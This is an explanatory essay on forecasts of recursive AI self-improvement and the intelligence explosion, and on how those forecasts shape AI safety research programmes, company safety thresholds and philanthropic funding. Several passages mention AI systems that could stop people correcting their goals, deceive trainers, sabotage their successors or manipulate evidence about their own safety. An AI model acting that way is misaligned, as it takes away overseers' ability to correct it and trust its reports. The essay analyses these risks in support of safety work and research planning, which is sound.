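# Predictions of AI self-improvement: how they steer safety research and funding, and how well they are supported

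## What is being predicted

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help build still better ones. Many people who work on or fund AI safety expect RSI to speed up AI progress, and some expect it to compress years of progress into months. The idea long predates the technology. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early thinking on the subject, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that machine thinking "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers".

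The classic argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and that human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

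The better machine follows logically from Good's definition, but it takes more than logic to get from better machines to runaway growth, which Good says would "unquestionably" follow. He had been just as sure in earlier work. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, wrote that an explosion would "clearly occur" once people set a good enough machine to designing an even better one, and Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, also used the word "unquestionably". In the 1962 essay he was more cautious on other points, allowing that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought the odds were against it, and offering 1978 only as a guess at the date. None of these passages gives an argument for the explosion.

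A better machine does research faster, but the next improvement may be harder to find than the last, and the definition does not determine which effect is larger. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote Good's sentence and respond that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if another input to research runs short.

### How companies make a frontier model

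A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day. Today it is usually a large language model, a neural network with a vast number of internal values, called weights, that the developer sets by training.

Researchers start with an idea, such as a change to the network's design or a new mix of training text. They code it and test it on small models, because a full-size test would cost too much. The computing power used for these trials is called experimental compute, and it makes up most of the cost of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs.

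The ideas that survive go into the final run, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text, mostly by predicting what comes next. This run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Engineers then refine the model. For example, the model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, an automatic checker marks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Engineers also connect the model to tools and test it before release.

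In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divide AI development into engineering and research. They report that Claude now writes most of the company's code and can match or beat skilled people at carrying out an experiment that someone else has specified. People remain better at choosing which problems matter and at seeing when an approach is a dead end. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more a person gets done with AI than without it, and "the automation of AI research" to mean AI doing some or all of the work of the people who design, train and test AI.

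An AI system can write the code for a training run and monitor it for faults, but even with full automation, the run would still take as long as the chips need to do the arithmetic.

### Four claims that often travel together

Anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion makes at least four claims, each of which could be true even if the next is false: that AI helps with AI research, that AI could do all of that research, that progress would then accelerate by itself, and that the acceleration would be extreme.

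If a company's researchers spend half their time writing code, an AI system that writes all the code instantly doubles the speed of research. Further improvements in its coding make no difference, because the other half of the work takes as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has met it in practice. As Claude produced more code, human review of the code became the new bottleneck. AI can therefore help a great deal without being able to do everything. Favaro and Clark think the most likely future is one in which AI development becomes substantially automated while people continue to set the directions and judge the results.

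Suppose next that AI does all the research at the company, on a fixed stock of chips. The automated researchers look for ways to run the same AI system on less computing power. Each time they double its efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. Suppose also, generously, that twice as many researchers do the work twice as fast. The first doubling takes 12 months. How long each later doubling takes depends on how much more work it requires than the one before.

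| Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Course of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times as much | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | slows down |
| 2 times as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 | holds a steady pace |
| 1.9 times as much | 12, 11.4, 10.8, 10.3 | speeds up gently |
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | speeds up violently |

AI does all of the research in every row, but progress slows down in the top row. Progress speeds up only where r, the ratio economists call the returns to research effort, is above 1, as it is in the bottom two rows.

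In the row where each doubling takes 1.9 times the work of the last, ten doublings take about eight years and the eleventh still takes seven months, which is acceleration but hardly an explosion. In the row where each takes 1.5 times the work, nine doublings take under four years and the tenth takes less than a month.

Acceleration can also stop early. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that runs at 50% efficiency. No AI system, however capable, could do more than double that. They expect AI to help much more with some parts of model training than with others, producing spurts of growth that stall once the parts it helps less limit overall progress.

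Their paper opens with a table of definitions that distinguishes most of these things. A feedback loop exists whenever a system's output today becomes an input tomorrow, which is true of most technologies. R&D automatability means that AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost, though a company might still employ the humans because of regulation or slow adoption. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI alone can keep progress speeding up, with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. The table defines an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time.

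The last definition is stricter than it sounds. The imaginary company's bottom row meets it because the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 48 months, which no real company could achieve. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally, and shows that growth can outrun every exponential curve without reaching infinity at a fixed date. Chan and colleagues use a looser meaning, in which AI accelerates progress so much that advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. This is close to Good's 1962 gloss of "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". It is also more useful for anyone who has to prepare, because a tenfold speed-up would strain a regulator whether or not the curve had a vertical asymptote. Chan and colleagues regard self-sustaining acceleration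 as necessary for an explosion that runs on software alone, but the gentle row of the table shows that it isn't sufficient.

"Recursive self-improvement" also has more than one meaning. Favaro and Clark reserve the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and write that "we are not there yet". Ord uses it whether people do nearly all of the work or none of it, and even if the gains soon taper off. By Ord's definition, recursive self-improvement is already under way. The wider definition is useful because it covers improvement at any speed. A separate term, "takeoff speed", describes how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

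### Software, hardware and two kinds of better

AI can feed back into its own progress through software or hardware. Software here includes algorithms, code, training data and the way a company organises its research. When an AI system finds a better algorithm, the company can use the improved system in research almost at once. AI already helps to design chips, but hardware improves more slowly because a better design has to pass through factories and data centres that take years to build. Ord calls the time for one full cycle of this feedback loop its generation time.

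This is why most of the current debate concerns a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which all the progress comes from better algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays roughly the same. If software alone were enough, neither a chip shortage nor slow construction would hold progress back. In reality, the stock of chips is growing quickly, and AI contributes to that growth. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which buys more chips and data. They consider this loop "self-evidently" real already for individual AI companies.

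"Better" has two meanings as well, more efficient and more capable. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. But a model that matches GPT-2 after less training is still only as good as GPT-2. A more capable system does things that earlier systems could not do with any amount of computing power.

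If a company finds a way to train models with less computation, it can train a more capable model on the chips it has. If it finds a way to run a finished model with less computation, it can run more copies of the same model. The imaginary company in the table did the second, so it ended up with a huge research staff no cleverer than the one it started with. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" and complains that many recent models of AI self-improvement describe nothing else, leaving a true intelligence explosion still to be modelled. He treats these models as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on their own intelligence. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the same gap, noting that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

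AI can also improve much faster at some tasks than at others. The loop only requires AI to get better at AI research, and much of that research, such as making code run faster, produces results that a machine can check within minutes. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow skills of this kind than across all skills. An AI company could then see explosive progress on its own measures while a hospital or a law firm noticed little change.

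### What researchers now call self-improvement

Much of the published work on self-improving AI deals with something more modest than what Good described. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, 74% of which appeared in 2026. It classes 393 as work on systems that improve while in use, for instance by criticising and revising their own drafts, and 340 as work on systems that train on data or rewards they generate themselves. Another 318 deal with ways of judging the quality of outputs, and 139 with AI that does research. The remaining 60 cover theory, limits and safety.

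The survey's main distinction, which cuts across these groups, is between bounded self-refinement and open-ended self-improvement. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed external standard, like a program that rewrites itself until it passes a set of tests. This process converges, and anyone can check the result. In open-ended self-improvement, the system also changes the standard or the process that produces the improvements, and it has nothing fixed outside itself to measure against. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers study the bounded kind, which is already common practice in industry. The survey also found that self-improvement works best where the check is strongest, as in formal proofs, and tends to go wrong where a model has to grade its own work.

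These counts reflect what is popular in academic research more than what is happening at the frontier, because the collection is a sample, keyword rules did most of the sorting, and the leading companies publish only part of what they do. Even if the counts were representative, the shortage of open-ended systems would not be evidence against an explosion. The survey classifies systems by who sets the standard, and progress can accelerate a good deal under a fixed standard. A company that kept cutting the cost of reaching the same test score would count as bounded, but it could still put all the savings back into research.

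Researchers rarely check whether a loop gets better at improving. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) read 114 studies of self-improving systems, and in 26 of them the researchers claimed to have produced a better improvement procedure. Only 4 of the 26 studies included a fair test of that claim, in which the earlier and later procedures get the same starting system and the same budget and their results are compared. Most of the others included some sort of comparison, usually favourable, but a better end product can also come from a longer search or a better starting point. To show that gains compound, researchers would have to repeat the fair test over several rounds and find the gains growing. The lack of such tests doesn't show that the effect is absent, but it does mean that the published experiments offer little direct support for the part of Good's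 argument that he considered beyond question.

The remaining questions are how much safety research and funding depend on the prediction, and how well the evidence supports it. The strength of the evidence may differ considerably among the four claims.

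## Which safety research rests on the prediction

One of the first organisations devoted to AI safety began as an attempt to build a self-improving AI system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to do this. Over the next few years he came to think that such a system would probably be a disaster unless someone first worked out how to give it the right goals. Researchers now call this problem alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. The institute made alignment its main work, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

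Yudkowsky thought a self-improving system might go from below human ability to far above it in weeks or even hours. It could then stop anyone from correcting its goals, so researchers would have to solve alignment beforehand, without practising on systems almost as strong. The institute therefore did mathematics instead of experiments, though there was also little to experiment on in those years. Its plan depended on the strongest of the four claims, that acceleration would be extreme, and on a single project getting so far ahead that nobody else's AI could restrain its system.

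Some of the mathematics dealt with self-improvement directly. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered an AI system that builds a successor only after proving that the successor will act safely. The successor acts only when it can prove an action safe, so the original system has to show that anything the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, implies that a consistent system of proof cannot establish its own reliability in this general sense. The AI system could then approve only successors that reason with a weaker system of proof than its own, and those successors' own successors would need a weaker one still. Fear of an intelligence explosion led people to this problem, but it arises whenever an AI system designs its replacement and has to show that the replacement is safe, even if the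 process takes a decade.

Yudkowsky's later argument depends less on self-improvement. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he writes that people get only one critical try at aligning a system strong enough to kill everyone, because failure leaves nobody to try again. This would apply equally to a system that took 20 years of ordinary engineering and one that built itself in a week. MIRI has since moved most of its effort from technical research to arguing for a halt.

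### Sudden or gradual takeoff

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated Yudkowsky in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. They disagreed less about speed than about whether one small team could pull ahead alone. Hanson thought that machines able to replace human workers might make the world economy double every few weeks or months, but he doubted that a small team could achieve this by itself. He argued that economies grow through many small improvements and that firms buy or copy most of what they use, so a project that tried to improve its AI in isolation would fall behind the rest of the world.

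Yudkowsky replied that a modest amount of evolution separates the human brain from a chimpanzee's, yet only humans build rockets. He also argued that an AI system could use its added intelligence to improve its own design, which evolution had no way to do with the brain. If he was right, the leading project would need a finished solution to alignment before it started. Hanson's view implied that many AI systems would compete and trade, and that people could deal with much of the danger as it appeared, through law and ordinary engineering.

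In 2018 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, published *Takeoff speeds*, an essay that accepts much of Yudkowsky's picture but disagrees that the change will be sudden. Christiano argued that someone will build an AI system that is mediocre at improving AI before anyone builds one that is superb at it, and that people will already be using the mediocre one. Progress will therefore have sped up by the time the superb system arrives, so it will gain less of an advantage. He thought the comparison with chimpanzees was misleading because evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, so that ability could appear abruptly. Engineers, however, look for useful abilities at every stage and benefit from each improvement along the way.

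Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% recently. Even a slow takeoff would be the fastest economic change in history. Christiano expected growth to accelerate but thought there would be plenty of warning.

The essay gave people who worried about superintelligence a reason to study existing models. If dangerous systems follow weaker ones built in much the same way, researchers can look for failures and test remedies in the weaker ones. It is hard to say how much the essay caused the shift toward this work. Christiano and colleagues had published a method for training AI on human preferences in 2017, a year before the essay, and the language models of 2019 to 2022 would have attracted researchers under almost any theory of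 takeoff.

Work on existing models depends on continuity, meaning that lessons from today's systems carry over to stronger ones. Yudkowsky doubts this, because trainers can't practice handling deception on a system too weak to deceive them. His doubt applies however fast AI improves, since old methods could stop working at some point in a 30-year takeoff and might keep working throughout a two-year one. The exception is work on faults in models that companies already use, which is useful without continuity.

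### Having AI do the alignment research

If AI is going to speed up AI research, it might speed up alignment research too. OpenAI made this its official plan in July 2023, when it set up a Superalignment team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The team intended to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run a great many of them. Its leaders wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, and they gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. The team broke up in May 2024, after both leaders resigned.

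Its best-known experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), used a stand-in for a problem nobody can yet study directly: how people could supervise an AI system smarter than themselves. The researchers had a weak model label the training examples for a stronger one, then measured how much of its ability the stronger model showed. The score runs from the weak model's own performance to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, a method that got the strong model to 70% would recover half of the gap. In April 2026 Anthropic gave this line of research to AI agents.

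Anthropic reports that two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 worth of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, since two people working for a week put in perhaps a tenth as many hours. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The most important limitation is that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents could make fast progress because the ceiling was known and every attempt got a score. When people supervise a system that is cleverer than they are, nobody has the correct answers needed to calculate a ceiling.

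OpenAI still has a plan of this kind. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), writes that the company wants automated researchers to work under human supervision on "both deep learning and alignment". He adds that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement is "not happening today" and that OpenAI should not pursue it until it can do so safely. Because the same automated researchers would advance both fields, alignment would advance faster than capability only if the company assigned enough of them to alignment, or if they were better at alignment work than at capability work.

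The plan depends on AI being able to automate alignment research. It does not depend on AI progress accelerating, and would be easier to carry out without acceleration, because people would have longer to check each generation's work before the next arrived. Expected acceleration is the reason for urgency, since alignment research by humans alone will come too late if AI development is about to outpace human researchers. Critics object that the plan is circular because it relies on an AI system that people do not yet know how to align. Its defenders answer that a system of roughly human ability is easier to check than a superintelligence. Whether that is enough depends on how well people can tell good alignment research from work that merely looks good.

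### Studying the explosion itself

Some researchers study the acceleration directly. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, simulated an economy in which AI takes over a growing share of tasks as the computing power and algorithms behind it improve. Some of those tasks are in AI research and chip design, so better AI speeds up further improvements in algorithms and computing power. Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. His median estimate was about three years.

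Davidson later moved to Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he and Daniel Eth asked whether better software could keep progress accelerating without more chips. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse considered what would follow if a century of technological progress took place in a decade. Besides alignment, their list of problems includes new weapons, seizures of power by small groups and the legal status of digital minds.

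Modelling of this sort assumes only that whether an explosion will happen is an open and important question. A model that convincingly showed that progress would slow down would be a success. The case for the preparations does depend on acceleration, or at least a real chance of it. Many of the problems on MacAskill and Moorhouse's list would exist anyway, but having to solve them all within a few years makes them an emergency.

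### Thresholds in company safety policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a policy that sets levels of AI ability at which the company will take stronger precautions. All three policies cover AI's ability to do AI research, alongside dangers such as biological weapons.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, sets a threshold for models that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of a large team of leading researchers. Models cross it if they can "fully substitute" for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five. They also cross it if AI progress undergoes a "dramatic acceleration", which Anthropic defines as "double the rate of progress" in overall capabilities. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring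 still more acceleration.

In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

At this threshold, Anthropic plans to pursue unusually ambitious security research, log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for signs of trouble, and conduct alignment assessments that draw on interpretability. It also plans to publish a risk report reviewed by at least one outside expert. Its recommendations for the whole industry go further, calling for each developer to make a strong argument that neither state-backed thieves nor its own chief executive could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the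 model has not acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard if other developers do not, but it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make such an argument if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and only while it keeps a significant lead.

Before February 2026, Anthropic had a firmer commitment to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. It replaced the commitment with the industry recommendations, regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

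The rewrite also removed a lower threshold, for models able to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Dropping the threshold just as Anthropic's models approached it invites suspicion, but the company did keep a related safeguard, a separate entry for models that work so widely inside AI companies that they could sabotage their successors. That entry can apply well before full automation. The remaining threshold then became harder to cross. In April, Anthropic compared progress only with the rate it would have expected without much help from AI, and asked whether the trend "could" lead to greater acceleration. Since July, the pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three model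 generations without such help, and greater acceleration must be likely.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for "AI Self-improvement". A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. This triggers stricter security. A model reaches Critical if it is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". OpenAI would recognise this by either of two signs. One is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The other is that, for several months, a generation of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to its o3 model, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. At Critical, the company is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

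It is uncertain how long a halt might last, but cybersecurity offers a precedent because its Critical level carries the same instruction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) announced that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI had paused internal work that did not comply with its new safeguards until it did, and then released the model to the public. In practice, the instruction required OpenAI to satisfy itself that its safeguards were adequate, which can take much less time than "halt" suggests.

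Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats AI research ability mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, because it could "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks". The previous version (September 2025) had one level for models whose use had substantially accelerated AI progress and another for models able to do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost. When a model reaches such a level, Google must reduce the remaining risk of severe harm to what it considers acceptable before releasing the model or using it internally in high-risk ways. Google can develop the model further without first reducing that risk, but it must judge that the model's weights are secure enough before doing so.

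Anthropic and OpenAI set different thresholds for acceleration. If AI tripled the pace of progress, a model could cross Anthropic's threshold but remain below OpenAI's Critical level, although the two companies measure from different baselines. All three companies make most of these judgements themselves. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) welcomes the new reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI thinks a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it would not honour, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse. The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and hacking ability but not for self-improvement.

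OpenAI made self-improvement a category of its own because of the risk of "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities". Acceleration is therefore both the stated reason for the tests that measure pace and what those tests logically require. The tests that measure full automation don't require it, because a company could pass them even if its progress were slowing down. Precautions would still make sense. Anthropic warns that by the time a company passes these tests, AI systems may carry out much of the research behind risk assessments, so people would have to consider whether the systems had manipulated the evidence about their own safety.

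### What each programme needs

In the table below, saying that a programme needs a claim means that the programme would lose its main purpose if the claim were false, regardless of what first drew people to the work.

| Programme | Needs acceleration | Needs only automation | Needs neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving alignment before a first self-improving system (early MIRI) | Yes, and it must be sudden and extreme | | |
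| Proving that an AI system's successor is safe | | Yes, at any speed | |
| Preparing society for an intelligence explosion | Yes, or a serious chance of it | | |
| Modelling takeoff speed | Only as an open question | | |
| Automated alignment research | | Yes, and AI must be good at alignment in particular | |
| Company thresholds for AI research ability | Tests of pace | Tests of full automation | |
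| Guarding against sabotage by AI inside AI companies | | Yes, and partial automation is enough | |
| Alignment experiments on existing models | | | Yes |
| Interpretability | | | Yes |
| Misuse prevention | | | Yes |
| Model evaluation | | Tests of AI research ability | Most other tests |

Interpretability is the attempt to work out what a neural network is doing from its internal activity. Its advocates often justify it by the speed of AI progress. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and set 2027 as a target for using interpretability to reliably detect most of a model's problems. But the research is useful wherever people rely on a network they do not understand, as hospitals and banks already do. Slower AI self-improvement would give researchers more time without making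 their work less useful. If AI systems come to do most safety research, interpretability would also offer a way to check them without relying on what they write about themselves.

Misuse prevention depends even less on the prediction. Without expert guidance, the model Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and, after 29 hours, had a working attack on a build that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Yet Astra solved 78% of the problems in a test of debugging OpenAI's own research experiments, below the company's provisional threshold for High self-improvement ability. A model can therefore be dangerous in a criminal's hands while it is still some way from automating AI research. Faster AI progress would make misuse prevention more urgent, because defenders would have less time between generations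 of attack tools.

Only some model evaluation, the testing of models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, rests on the prediction. A test of whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon is worth running whatever happens to AI research. OpenAI tests for self-improvement because it thinks automation may lead to rapid acceleration. For Astra, these tests included finding bugs in past experiments, writing fast code for the company's own chips and training a small language model on a single chip. To assess this ability, Google also looks at how much its own work has sped up, because it does not expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does. When it tests for misuse, by contrast, it has to allow for outsiders who try harder than its own testers to bring out a model's dangerous abilities.

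## How the prediction moves money

Research on AI safety has long depended on donations, and the largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving also pays for vaccines, malaria prevention and campaigns for farm animals, so it has to weigh AI against other causes. It has explained its choices publicly for more than a decade.

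### Why Open Philanthropy chose AI

Open Philanthropy's 2015 report *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a fast takeoff could leave a system with the wrong goals in a position of enormous power. The staff recommended his book *Superintelligence* but did not adopt his view of takeoff speed. They called the pace "highly uncertain" and pointed out that chess programs took decades to get from the level of a strong club player to beating everyone. They favoured preparing anyway, because the danger was plausible, the stakes were extremely large and hardly anyone was working on it. MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford each had a budget of about $1 million a year.

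In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, made AI a major priority and set out his case in the essay *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The case depended on the prospect of "transformative AI", which Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. That definition covers AI of any origin, self-improving or not. Karnofsky gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and worried mainly about misuse and accidents. He mentioned rapid, unexpected progress only as something that could make both worse by leaving society less time to adapt, and he thought it might come from a few conceptual breakthroughs with very general uses. AI doing its own research was not part of his case.

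The expected date of transformative AI mattered more. Karnofsky wrote that AI would still have been a focus area, but a lower priority, if the chance of transformative AI within 20 years had been negligible. A forecast of self-improvement can therefore affect a funder's decisions by bringing the expected date forward, even if the funder doesn't cite self-improvement as a reason.

Open Philanthropy later paid its own staff to study when advanced AI might arrive and how fast it might progress. Ajeya Cotra estimated in 2020 when transformative AI might become affordable. Tom Davidson examined in 2021 whether AI could cause explosive economic growth, and published the takeoff simulation in 2023. This research came at least four years after the decision to prioritise AI, so it cannot explain that decision, and it is hard to tell how much it shaped later grants. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter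 from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reports that Davidson, Cotra and their colleague Joe Carlsmith all left during 2025. He also admits that there is a large gap between a good theoretical paper on using AI labour for safety and a plan for funding such work.

### Six times as much in two years

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety, security and the training of new researchers in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, is expected to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch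 AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three. Because some commitments cover several years, researchers will not spend the full $1 billion in 2026.

The head of the programme gives two reasons for the hurry. First, many experts and the programme head now expect transformative AI sooner than they did. The programme head bases this on rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write software, the revenue of AI companies and personal experience of using AI. Second, Coefficient Giving expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be large enough to use their money well. The programme head does not list self-improvement as a reason, and thinks most of the work is "worth doing even under long timelines", but the expected date clearly affects the pace. A $10 million grant for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety took 12 days from first conversation to approval,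 and one team plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years.

George Rosenfeld, the deputy director, draws a closer connection in *A personal letter on transformative AI* (Rosenfeld, 2026). He tells friends and family that AI agents already speed up AI development, and quotes Cotra's view from March that AI research "really could be automated this year". He also writes of hundreds of years of progress squeezed into months or years. But his team works on the dangers of misuse, extreme concentration of power and AI takeover, any of which could arise without a feedback loop. Self-improvement is therefore one of several reasons Coefficient Giving thinks time is short, and that belief affects how much it gives and how fast.

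Another cause of the increase, largely unrelated to forecasts of takeoff, is that AI has made many people rich and some of them donate. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate that share listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If donors gave away a tenth of that each year, they would give roughly $40 billion, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Anthropic went public in November. The technology news site TNW considers it a problem that the money for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. This dependence also means that a growing safety budget is not a measure of growing belief in an intelligence explosion.

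### Other donors, governments and the companies

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the clearest case of a donor moved by the prediction. Asked in *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018* which early arguments were most persuasive, he answered that "the main realization is the idea of recursive self-improvement", which he had learned from Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias. He still thought that a system in a laboratory might begin improving itself until nobody could turn it off, but by then he also took seriously a slower danger, in which AI systems too opaque to redesign themselves nevertheless become better planners than people. The forecast also affected when he gave. He thought it quite likely that the human economy would not survive human-level AI, so he saw no point in keeping money that might become worthless.

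Tallinn gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where panels of recommenders judge the applications. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) puts the year's main round at $34.33 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts the 89 recipients by what their websites describe and counts about 86% of the money, or roughly $30 million, as AI funding. For 2026, the fund plans to give between $20 million and $40 million, including separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

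The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn also helped to found, ran the first large grant programme in the field in 2015 with $10 million from Elon Musk. About 300 applicants asked for nearly $100 million in total. The institute's research priorities mentioned "rapid, sustained self-improvement" as one subject among many, and its call for proposals also covered legal liability, autonomous weapons and unemployment. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the institute cryptocurrency then valued at about $665 million. The usual tallies do not include a current yearly figure for its AI safety grants.

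Governments justify their spending differently. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million, and has since raised the total to £27 million and named the first 60 recipients. The project's partners include Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the foundation Schmidt Sciences. The institute argues that methods which work on today's models may fail on more capable and autonomous ones. This argument requires AI to keep improving, whether people or machines do the improving. The institute also pays researchers to test models.

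The AI companies' own safety spending is the least well known, because they do not publish comparable totals. OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team was unusual because it gave a figure that outsiders could hold the company to. Any total would also depend on accounting choices. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could record the cost as safety or product development. At least one company, Anthropic, cites self-improvement as a reason to do more safety work. It warns that AI able to build its own successors could raise the risk of people losing control, which would make it much more important to secure, monitor and shape such systems.

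The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, gives the broadest recent comparison of donors. The table uses its estimates for every donor except Coefficient Giving. The *Bulletin*'s figure for Coefficient Giving is about $400 million for 2025, because it counts all the public grants in two of the organisation's funds.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Part played by self-improvement in the published reasons |
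|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Affects timing and size |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Varies, since it mostly advises other donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Absent from its listed aims, which include biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Absent from its listed aims, which are misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems |
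| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Tallinn's original reason, later joined by others |
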